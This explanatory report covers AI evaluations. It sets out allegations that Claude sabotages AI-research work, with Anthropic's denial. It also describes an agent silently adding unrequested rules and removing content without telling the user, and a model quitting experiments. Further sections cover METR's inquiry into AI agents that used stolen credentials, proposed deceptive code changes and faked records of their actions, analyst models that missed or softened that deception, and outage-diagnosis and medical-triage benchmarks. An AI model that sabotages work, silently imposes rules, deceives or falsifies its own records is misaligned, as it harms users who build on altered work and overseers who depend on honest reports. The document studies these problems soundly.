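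Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time". Arbus added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, which left it roughly as capable as Opus 5.5 in areas such as kernel work (writing the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip). In a longer post that Friday, Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work and attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it wrote for itself during a long task. As of 28 November, KIberblick had found no formal company statement beyond these posts.

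The users' evidence is weak. Astropulse's comparison does not show what each model started with or whether the two tasks were equally hard. Gemini was looking for sabotage, and an auditor told to find it can probably find a suspicious choice in almost any large program. Schirano also reported that Claude would admit to a "mistake", but a language model will often agree with an accusation, so the admission reveals little about the cause.

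Anthropic's denial still leaves much open. If Anthropic limits a skill in training, it deliberately reduces what the customer gets, but this triggers no notice because no other model takes over. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) quotes an Anthropic support page that promises a notice for every fallback. Anthropic could keep that promise and still give a user worse help with kernels than the model could otherwise have given, and the user would never learn why. The June safeguard also shows that Anthropic was once willing to hide a limit. Its listed methods included changing the user's prompt and altering the model's internal calculations as it ran. Anthropic's system card mentions that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which a user could easily have taken for ordinary mistakes.

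Overcaution explains one complaint better than a limit on AI research does. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' stated skin-tone preferences and had spoiled a model for estimating IQ. Pearl describes timestamped posts in which the agent seems to agree to a policy on race, then removes it without reporting the change. Many people would object to the product, but an agent that objects should tell its user. A silent change is harmful whatever caused it, because the user will build on the work without knowing it was altered.

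Some failures may occur because the model quits early. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's system card, that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, so Fable users could see the same behavior and take it for obstruction.

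#### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Arbus's account of the training limit implies that Fable 5.2 should do about as well as Opus 5.5 over many repeated kernel tasks, which anyone with access to both models can check. If Fable 5.2 does much worse, the stated limit can't be the whole explanation.

A tester could also give Fable the same programming task with two stated purposes, such as speeding up a weather simulation and speeding up the training of a language model. A missing skill would hurt both versions equally. If Fable does worse only on the language-model version, the topic is affecting its performance, but the result wouldn't show whether the cause is a safeguard added during serving or a tendency the model acquired in training. To find out, Anthropic or an outside auditor would have to run the same parameters with the serving safeguards removed, or publish a record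 of every intervention on the disputed sessions.

If the agent was overcautious, its notes from the session should contain a rule that the user never gave, written before the work went wrong. Arbus says that users can ask Claude to review and remove such rules. A user can then replay the task several times from the same point, both with the rule and without it. If the work is repeatedly bad with the rule and good without it, the rule is very likely the cause.

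Ordinary errors should appear at a similar rate in equally difficult programming tasks that have nothing to do with AI. Audits like Astropulse's would be more convincing if the auditor didn't know which model wrote each program and if the programs came from several models. If the auditor found "active decisions" to slow things down in every model's code, the finding wouldn't be specific to Claude. Nobody has published a comparison of this kind, so a deliberate limit during serving remains possible but unsupported.

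### What a test report must record

A score describes one configuration on one date, and that configuration includes the tester's own equipment. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench got 81% when they tested GPT-5.5, while Anthropic got 83% with the same agent software and effort setting. The difference could be due to chance or to the machines. Anthropic had switched to that agent software because its previous choice timed out 2.7 times as often at one effort setting.

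For someone else to reuse a result, or to find out later why it no longer holds, the report needs to include:

- the exact model version, and the date and time of every run;
- the route to the model, such as the provider's own interface, a cloud company or a product like Claude Code, with the product's version number;
- the effort setting, temperature and limits on length and time, including any that the tester left at their defaults;
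- the full instructions and tools the model received, as far as the tester can see them;
- the account's permissions, including any vetted access;
- which model answered each request, whether fallback was on, and whether a refusal counted as a failure;
- how long each session lasted, how long it sat idle, and what notes or rules the agent carried over;
- the test questions, the scoring method, the number of runs and the raw outputs, so that another person can repeat the test or score it differently.

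The provider of a hosted model doesn't normally disclose the batch size, the type of chip or the current version of a classifier, so a customer can't record everything that matters, and the date is only a rough substitute for the missing details. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can set nearly all of these details and keep them unchanged until an incident. Even then, a compressed copy of the model needs its own test, because the published scores may come from the full version.

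## Answers that mislead investigators: outage diagnosis and an inquiry assisted by AI

If a model refuses to diagnose an outage, the investigator knows at once that it hasn't done the work. But if it reads the logs and names the wrong cause, the investigator gets a confident report full of times and server names, and may spend an hour acting on it before anyone notices the mistake.

Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from tests of outage diagnosis. A large web service consists of dozens or hundreds of small programs that call one another, so a fault in one program often causes errors in another. Engineers look for the original fault, called the root cause, using metrics (measurements such as memory use), logs, and traces, which record the path of a single request from program to program.

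### How tests of outage diagnosis work

Testers usually take a working copy of a service, break something on purpose and record the results. An agent receives the records and names the suspected fault, and a program compares its answer with the fault the testers introduced.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) contains 59 incidents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running such services. In one, users see failures on a website's front end. A successful agent uses the alerts to find the start of the trouble, narrows it to front-end traffic with the traces and logs, and then finds a network rule that blocks the front end. The agent has to name that rule in its answer.

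An agent that misses any of the true causes scores zero. If it names them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so naming the network rule and one service that did not cause the outage earns 0.5. Each model attempts every incident three times. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol leads the latest leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6%.

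One model can score 56% by diagnosing 56% of the incidents perfectly and failing the rest, and another by finding the cause every time but usually naming a wrong one as well. A team that can quickly check two possible causes might well prefer the second model.

Other tests score answers differently. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) has 335 failures with over 68 GB of records, and an answer counts only if every part is correct. The best model scored 11.34% in January 2025. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* results page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models on 500 cases and scored the answers both strictly and loosely. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built RCAtlas, a test of 90 cases from eight public datasets, and checked whether the first cause the agent named was a true one.

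| Test | Cases | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 | Every part of the answer is correct | 34.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ITBench-AA | 59 | All causes found, with a deduction for false ones | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| OpenRCA 2.0, strict | 500 | Exactly the right set of causes | 20.7% (average of 11 models) |
| OpenRCA 2.0, loose | 500 | At least one correct service | 76.0% (average of 11 models) |
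| RCAtlas | 90 | The first cause named is correct | 87.0% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |

The 11 models therefore succeed on about a fifth of the cases under the strict rule and about three quarters under the loose one. The loose figure is more relevant to an engineer who will check each suspect in turn, and the strict figure to a company that wants software to repair the fault without a person.

### Right answers without evidence, and wrong ones that look right

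Fang and colleagues also recorded how each fault had spread through the system. The models named a correct service in 76.0% of cases but traced a true path from it to the visible symptoms in 61.5%. So in nearly a fifth of the cases where they named a correct service, they didn't show how it caused the symptoms. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a test with 754 cases, reports that in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on another, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it.

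A test can count these answers as successes because the testers know what they broke. In a real outage nobody knows the cause in advance, so investigators can only tell a sound diagnosis from a lucky guess by checking the evidence. Guessing can also succeed in a test. Bi and colleagues cite audits of some public datasets in which simple rules, or assumptions made without looking at the records, earned high scores.

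Wrong answers can look as good as right ones. In one RCAtlas case, a shop's inventory service becomes unreachable. The shopping-cart service keeps calling it, gets no connection and reports errors. The inventory service reports no errors, because requests have stopped reaching it. An agent that looks for the component with the most errors will blame the cart service, and two published agents did. One followed a fixed procedure that did not include reading the logs. The other followed the chain of calls down to the cart service and stopped there.

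GPT-6 Luna got the case right when it could write its own database queries. It first counted failing calls by service, which pointed to the cart. It then searched the logs and found 1,291 lines in which the inventory service had refused the cart's connections. Finally, it checked the inventory service and saw its requests fall from about 1,450 a minute to none. The two agents that blamed the cart were also running on Luna, so the difference came from the program around the model.

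Bi and colleagues found that, across the whole test, programs that left the investigation to the model averaged 65 to 77% on three mid-priced models, while published agents with partly fixed procedures averaged 16 to 53%. An outage team that buys a specialised diagnosis product could therefore get worse answers than the same model would give with plain access to the data.

This result also helps with a disagreement about what causes bad diagnoses. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran OpenRCA's original agent with five older models, for a total of 1,675 runs. The agent misread data it had retrieved in 71.2% of the runs, skipped relevant components or measurements in 63.9%, and mistook a symptom for the cause in 39.9%. A prompt requiring an explicit hypothesis for every kind of metric made the agent look more widely, but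 it misread the data about as often as before. Kim and colleagues blame the agent's design rather than the models, because all five models had these problems.

The agent's design and the model both seem to matter a great deal. In Bi and colleagues' test, the same agent found the cause in 32.2% of cases with GPT-6 Luna and 63.3% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When OpenAI's Codex replaced that agent, the rate with Flash rose to 85.6%.

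### What the tests leave out

Bi and colleagues screened 542 published cases and kept 348. They dropped cases with several faults at once, cases in which the faulty component was missing from the data, and cases in which neither a model nor an automatic check could find any trace of the fault. They also dropped 69 cases because the system was already misbehaving before the fault began. Screening makes the comparison of methods fair, since nobody can find a fault that left no trace. But real outages aren't screened, and more than a third of even these published cases were dropped.

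Outages with several simultaneous faults are especially confusing. If engineers fix one of two faults and the errors continue, they may conclude that their diagnosis was wrong and undo a correct repair. An agent that names only one fault makes this mistake more likely.

When the decisive data are missing, an agent should say that the records don't show the cause, but neither RCAtlas nor ITBench-AA rewards this response. No answer and a wrong answer both score zero, so guessing never lowers an agent's score. During an outage, a wrong answer can be much worse than none.

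ITBench-AA and Cloud-OpsBench also use snapshots, which stay the same however long the agent takes. In an outage, people restart servers, undo recent updates and redirect traffic during the investigation. These actions leave marks in the logs, and a restart may erase evidence. An agent then has to separate the effects of the fault from those of people's attempts to fix it.

*SREGym* (2026) comes closer to these conditions. Its 90 problems run on a live system with background noise and include linked failures and failures that persist after their trigger has gone. Results for leading agents differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure, so an average score poorly predicts how an agent will handle any particular outage.

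Even a live test has a known answer, which can be narrower than what engineers want to know. An agent loses points on ITBench-AA for naming the tool the testers used to inject a fault, although that tool caused the outage. In a real outage, engineers who found a network rule blocking their website would want to know what had put it there.

The tests don't charge for a false lead either. Suppose that engineers would find the cause in 60 minutes on their own. A model suggests a cause that is correct with probability $p$, and testing the suggestion takes $t$ minutes. If a wrong suggestion sends them back to the beginning, the expected time is

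$$t + 60(1-p)$$

If the model is right 85% of the time and a test takes 10 minutes, the expected time falls to 19 minutes. If the test takes 45 minutes, for example because it requires setting up new servers, the expected time is 54 minutes and the model hardly helps. A model that is right 55% of the time would lengthen the expected time to 72 minutes with the 45-minute test, but would still cut it to 37 minutes with the 10-minute test. The time needed to check a suggestion can therefore matter as much as the model's accuracy. The formula also favors the model, because it assumes that a wrong suggestion doesn't make the outage worse or continue to influence people afterwards.

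### What engineers report from real outages

Alex Palcuie's talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, given at the QCon London conference in 2026, is the most detailed account of a model's part in real outages. Palcuie works at Anthropic on keeping Claude running and uses Claude during outages, but says that it does not fix them.

The talk describes Claude as superhuman at gathering information but much less dependable at interpreting it. On New Year's Eve, Claude Opus 4.5 was returning a growing number of server errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. It found a fault in the code that handles images, then noticed that each failing request contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, which someone had created along with some 3,800 dormant ones. Claude concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported a software bug and looked no further.

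Anthropic's servers save time by keeping earlier work on prompts in a cache. When they lose the cache, they must reprocess a great many prompts at once, and a graph shows requests roughly doubling at the moment the errors appear. Claude then says that demand has risen and Anthropic needs more servers. Palcuie has corrected this mistake six or seven times. A note in Claude's standing instructions fixes this one case, but Claude still confuses correlation with cause in others.

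New members of the team tend to believe Claude's explanation because the graph looks like a shortage of servers, but Palcuie recognises the pattern from earlier outages. This misdiagnosis leads Palcuie to say "we can't trust LLMs for incident response".

Claude has a similar weakness when it writes reports on past outages. It produces a readable account from the chat messages and meeting transcripts, but it settles on a single cause. It can't explain, for instance, why nobody had tested the backup database. Palcuie asks Claude to mark doubtful points for a person to resolve and urges colleagues not to share a report before someone has reviewed it. Otherwise a wrong explanation enters the company's records, and people and models later learn from it.

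Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives a more favourable account. An engineer there built an agent that responds first when the company's automated software tests break. One night about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a new feature that morning. Previously, the engineer would have expected to spend an hour on the problem.

The two accounts are fairly consistent. Claude linked the missing tests to a change that happened at the same time, and that kind of reasoning fails with the server graph. This reasoning works better where the company records every change and can easily reverse one. For outages, Palcuie similarly advises undoing a recent update that Claude suspects, if that is easy, and seeing whether the errors stop.

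Neither account gives an error rate for Claude. Palcuie's criticism still has some credibility, because an Anthropic employee has little reason to exaggerate Claude's faults. Palcuie also had advantages that most teams lack, including unlimited use of the model and colleagues who train it.

### METR's inquiry into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, METR (2026) published its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face and described how far it could trust its own AI analysts. According to Semafor, three outside investigators, including a contractor from Redwood Research, worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the attacking agents' work, often many millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, one person reading full-time would have needed more than 30 years to finish them.

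The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which now leads ITBench-AA, for most of the reading. Its agents directed other agents and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with the work at first, but the investigators noticed this and OpenAI gave them access without the classifiers.

The errors in the analysis took longer to find. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made a draft figure, and the investigators didn't realise for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. Sol searched for transcripts in which the attacking agents had faked the record of their own actions and found 96, but the investigators came across several cases it had missed.

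Other mistakes were errors of judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. Sol never plainly described this as malicious and deceptive in its write-up. The investigators then had a second analyst, running on the same model, review the episode. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. This second review made matters worse by repeating the bias and appearing to confirm it.

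METR also couldn't rule out deliberate deception. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators caught no analyst lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if one had.

The investigators tried to check the work by hand, but a short excerpt made little sense without the many pages around it, and the most important findings were often hard to find in the analysts' reports. Checking was easier where an independent record existed. For example, OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the investigators used them to test their method of reconstructing the times of the others. But such records could not establish whether an agent had meant to deceive someone.

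METR believes that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written reports whose confidence better matched the evidence. This is a judgement, since nobody gave the same transcripts to a team of people. METR adds that better prompts improved the results somewhat.

The investigators write that AI helped them understand the incident dramatically faster, and that they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time without it. Semafor's judgment that the inquiry "came up short" as a real-world test of using AI to counter AI is too harsh on them. Their account was probably right in outline, with an unknown number of errors in the details. That may be good enough for a public report, which they revised twice as more data came in, but a security team deciding which credentials to cancel needs the details to be right.

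### Whether stronger models close the gap

On diagnosis tests, stronger models clearly do better. Bi and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna and the more capable GPT-6.1 Sol three times on every case, once with Codex and once with a simple program for querying the data:

| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct, with Codex | 68.9% | 87.0% |
| First answer correct, with database queries | 68.5% | 84.1% |
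| Solved in some of the three attempts but not all | 32–36% | 7–8% |

Sol also made fewer queries than Luna. More reasoning time led both models to examine more of the system but raised accuracy by only two to four percentage points.

Progress is harder to see among the most capable models. GPT-6 Astra, which ranks above GPT-6.1 Sol on a general ability index, scored 86.7% on RCAtlas with Codex, about the same as Sol. On ITBench-AA, Astra used the fewest steps of any model but didn't make the top three, all of which scored above 52%. The tests may partly explain this. RCAtlas has 90 cases, so a score of 87% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a modest improvement could easily go undetected. Bi and colleagues also couldn't afford to test the most expensive models, such as Fable and Opus.

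The errors that remain may be harder to catch. Luna gave a wrong first answer about 31% of the time with either program, and roughly half of those errors were on cases it never solved in three attempts. The other half were on cases it sometimes got right, so a team that ran Luna again would often see the answer change and know to be careful. Sol makes far fewer errors, but its published rates imply that most of them are on cases it never solves, so running it again is less likely to expose a mistake.

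A good score on these tests is also weak evidence that a model can handle an inquiry like METR's. An RCAtlas case has one faulty component, and GPT-6.1 Sol can typically identify it within a minute. METR's analysts had to decide what mattered in a very large record and what the actors intended. Some of the work of investigating an ordinary break-in, such as finding the account the intruder used, resembles an RCAtlas case, and stronger models will probably take over much of it. Explaining what the intruder was after is closer to what METR's analysts did.

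The systems that models have to diagnose are changing too. Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google uses AI in its operations, that AI has caused several jumps in the complexity of those systems. Palcuie worries that cheaper software will lead to more software and stranger failures, though agents might also help simplify the software.

Palcuie also worries that engineers will become less able to check the model's work. Experienced engineers can tell a loss of stored results from a real shortage of servers because they have been through such outages. If Claude handles the easy outages, junior engineers will get less of that practice, and fewer of them will notice when its diagnosis is wrong.

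## A medical trial in which good test scores did not carry over to patients

People who ask a language model about their own symptoms are usually in a worse position than an engineer reading an outage diagnosis, because they may not know which facts the model needs and have little experience to check its answer against. Bean and colleagues at Oxford measured how much this matters in a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

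### The trial's main result

The volunteers, who weren't ill, received medical scenarios written by the researchers and had to say what the problem was and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use another method. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, most of the control group used Google or another search engine.

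| Who assessed the scenario | Identified the condition |
|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% |
| People using other methods | Over 40% |

The models' users did somewhat worse than people with a search engine, though someone who had seen only the first row would have expected the models to help a great deal.

No single step has to go badly wrong to produce such a drop. Suppose that users give the model enough information 60% of the time, and that they adopt a correct answer 60% of the time when the model offers one. The share who end up with the right condition is then

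$$0.949 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.34$$

The two 60% rates are invented, but other studies have looked at each of these steps separately.

### What the model never learns

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) studied the start of the conversation. They wrote four cases in which a patient opens with a vague message and reveals the signs of danger later. One begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning." The patient turns out to have diabetes, has skipped insulin and is breathing abnormally, which suggests ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

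In July 2026 the researchers sent these messages to OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In the vomiting case, no first reply included a question about chronic illness or regular medicines. OpenAI's model suggested toast, rice and bananas. A patient who felt too sick to read a long reply, or who thought the advice was enough, might never have mentioned the insulin.

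The models did better when the first message sounded alarming. All three replied to "chest hurt" with warning signs and questions. The risk is therefore greatest when a serious illness starts with an ordinary complaint, and a test that lists all the symptoms at the start can't detect that risk.

Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the most important questions first, correct unsafe plans and write a summary for a clinician. Without it, the models had given home-care advice before getting any answers in 9 of 12 combinations. With it, they did so in none, and they wrote summaries in 10, up from none. But in the vomiting case, still only one of the three models asked at the start about chronic illness or medicines. The study is small, with one run per combination and cases chosen to show the problem, so it doesn't measure how often these failures occur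 in ordinary use.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes the missing questions to how developers train models. In its account, training teaches a model to continue the text it has and to please the user, so the model "had the knowledge to ask" but no objective that made it notice a missing fact and ask about it. Hua and colleagues' result partly supports this explanation, since a few sentences of instruction changed the order of the conversation. But the instruction was much less successful at getting the models to ask the one question that mattered, which suggests that telling a model to ask questions isn't enough.

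### What the user does with the answer

A Berlin trial removed the first problem, participants leaving out symptoms, by having the researchers enter the cases themselves. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 descriptions that patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and looking after themselves, then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker.

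The share of correct choices went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT's advice, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with advice from another program, Ada. Giving ChatGPT the complete case was therefore not enough to improve people's decisions.

One possible reason is that ChatGPT's advice was hardly better than the participants' own judgement. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of earlier studies, gives accuracy ranges for judging how urgent a condition is of 57.8 to 76.0% for language models and 47.3 to 62.4% for laypeople, so the ranges overlap. The Oxford models' 94.9% was for naming a condition, which is a different task.

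The other possibility is that people don't follow good advice. In interviews for the Berlin study, some participants said they accepted a recommendation because it fitted what they already knew, and some said they felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. If people mainly accept advice that fits their own view, correct answers will be least helpful to the people who are most mistaken.

### Why exams and simulated patients miss this

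A medical exam question contains the facts needed to answer it. Somebody has already interviewed the patient, decided which symptoms matter and put them in order, which is a large part of the work in ordinary medicine. Hua and colleagues cite a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and interview matched the final one in 66 cases. A high exam score shows that a model can use a good medical history, but it is little evidence of whether the model can get one from a frightened person using a phone.

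Testers can let a second language model play the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Hua and colleagues did this for two of their cases. Their simulated patient, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered only what the tested model asked, so the test could show whether the model asked the right question. A fixed script reveals the decisive fact whether or not the model asks for it. But the simulated patient also answered every time, and it never got tired, misread a question or closed the chat after the first paragraph, as a real patient might.

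Simulated people can also be too alike and too capable. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) compares real and simulated people on a short reasoning test and on which sources they would consult about a restaurant or a medicine. Every simulated person running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks on the test, so the researchers couldn't study how weaker and stronger reasoners differ.

Other models reproduced some human patterns and missed others. Real people with higher scores were more likely to phone the restaurant, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reproduced that link. Higher-scoring people were also more likely to ask friends or family about a medicine, but none of the three newer models reproduced this. All three instead linked high scores to checking a video's cited sources, a link the researchers did not find in people. A simulation that gets one kind of behaviour right may therefore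 get another wrong. When a simulation is used to test a medical chatbot, the people missing from it may well be those who describe their symptoms worst.

### Tests of emergencies in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health product for the public, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judges how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative said the symptoms were nothing much. The product had to recommend one of four options: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

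ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option than the emergency department in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). The figure got a lot of attention, but all 64 responses came from four cases: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the product never underestimated the urgency. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but had trouble with illnesses that are dangerous because they are likely to get worse.

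The product also applied a safeguard inconsistently. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old patient described suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message. This is a case of input shift, since adding text that had no bearing on the danger switched off the safeguard.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test itself had produced much of the 52%. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the product pick a letter and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the four emergency cases, without the 16 variations, to six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6:

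| How the case was put and answered | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original wording, original answer format | 17% |
| Patient's wording, answer in prose | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer as one letter | 21% |

All the prose answers scored as errors advised the patient to be seen soon. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. The scoring reduced this to "within 24 to 48 hours". The doctor who audited a sample of answers thought this kind of advice was safe and also disagreed with the original label for the asthma case.

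The objection is a good one, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the one-letter format may have changed the advice as well as the score. A conditional plan also works only if the patient follows it, which means finding the meter, reading it correctly and remembering the threshold. The Oxford result is a reason to doubt that people will do this. About 60% of the prose answers made the next step depend on information the models didn't have, so the outcome depended on a second message that the test didn't allow. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to include that message, with the patient's replies written in advance.

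When researchers test newer models alone, the results vary by model and subject. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in four of 50 high-risk responses about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time and generally recognised immediate emergencies. But half the cases were such emergencies, so a program that sent everybody to hospital would have scored 50%.

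Users also can't rely on a model to report low confidence when it is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high in all 23. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found that reducing the randomness of one model's answers made its advice more consistent, but the model still underestimated cases with warning signs.

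Models can also give worse answers as a conversation continues. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests them on questions and follow-ups that people put to doctors on an internet forum. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 16.2 points lower on the second, while Claude Haiku fell 25 points from 72.3. Follow-up questions may be harder, but one wrong answer also made another 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely.

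### Whether the Oxford result still holds

Current models have more medical knowledge than the three older ones in the Oxford trial, but this could improve identification of the condition by at most about five points, because GPT-4o and the others already identified it 94.9% of the time when they had the whole scenario. A newer model would have to help in other ways, by asking better questions or giving answers that people find easier to use. In Hua and colleagues' transcripts from July 2026, current models still give advice first, though a short instruction can change this.

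The gap is between a model's score and its users' score, so finding out whether it has narrowed with newer models requires testing people as well as the models. Huazhong University of Science and Technology has run a much larger trial of this kind, with 6,360 participants. The registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* gives its completion date as July 2025. According to Syfrah, a site that lists clinical trials, each participant read one of 48 cases, guessed the cause and the urgency, looked for information with either DeepSeek or a search engine, and then answered again. Comparing the two sets of answers can show whether using the model led people to abandon a correct first guess.

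A second objection is that the Oxford scenarios were invented. A volunteer reading about a headache doesn't feel it, and can't notice a symptom that the text leaves out. Real patients know their own bodies better and have more reason to take care. They may also be in pain, afraid or confused, and they have no written account to copy from. Some of these differences would help real patients and others would hinder them, so the trial's exact figures may not apply to them. The Berlin study used real patients' descriptions and also found no benefit from ChatGPT, although its participants were not the patients either.

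The objection that matters most for incidents is that the volunteers had no medical training.

### What carries over to trained responders

The user's training seems to make a large difference. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a model and 32.4% without one. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did. These students knew enough to describe a case properly and recognise a plausible answer, but not enough to solve it alone. A security engineer facing an unfamiliar kind of attack is in much the same position.

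Professional training doesn't protect people from a model's mistakes, however. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 doctors made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. The invitation didn't tell them that the model's answer and its citations were wrong on some questions. The model made the doctors more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on it when it was wrong. An incident team could likewise get better results on most days but make a confident error when the model misreads the log.

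The Oxford figures shouldn't be applied to an incident team, because a responder can give the model the log itself instead of a description from memory, and can often test a suggestion within minutes, whereas a patient can't easily test for a blood clot at home. But a responder still chooses which log to send. If the intruder came in through a system that nobody thought to include, the model lacks key evidence, like a model told about the vomiting but not the insulin. A tired engineer may also accept the explanation that fits what the team already suspects. Neither problem arises in a test that gives the model a complete set of records, and only a trial with the team's own staff would show how often they occur.

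---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not use the published Oxford paper (S8). The researcher noted that the tool blocked the preprint and returned an instruction not to seek it elsewhere, and I saw no decision clearing the published copy. I took the trial results above from accounts on other pages, so the section lacks the trial's full design, its transcript analysis and its own comparison with exam questions and simulated patients. I have not checked the section's figures against the paper. If you clear S8, I can add the missing parts.

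## Tests built from real conversations: OpenAI's production evaluations

Researchers made up most of the cases in the medical tests. A company whose models are in use can instead test a new model on conversations people have had with an older one. In December 2025, OpenAI's researchers described a way of doing this, which they called production evaluation ("production" is the software industry's word for real use) and now call deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives results from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

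### How the method works

Suppose that OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X. The test has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of messages that users recently sent to Y. They keep each message and the conversation before it, and delete everything after it. Software removes names and other identifying details.
2. X writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
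3. An automated audit searches X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A language model with fixed instructions checks each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on a list. The share of replies that contain it becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with X, and the researchers compare the two rates.

If $K$ of $N$ replies show a behaviour, the forecast is

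$$\frac{K+\tfrac{1}{2}}{N+1}$$

The added half keeps the forecast above zero for a behaviour that never appears in the sample. If the behaviour appears in none of 100,000 replies, for example, the forecast is 0.5 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work.

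The list of tracked behaviours in Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) does not include false refusals, so the published forecasts do not cover whether a model will refuse to help a defender. But OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as suitable for any property of a model in use, so the company could add a grader for false refusals.

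### Forecasts and the rates after release

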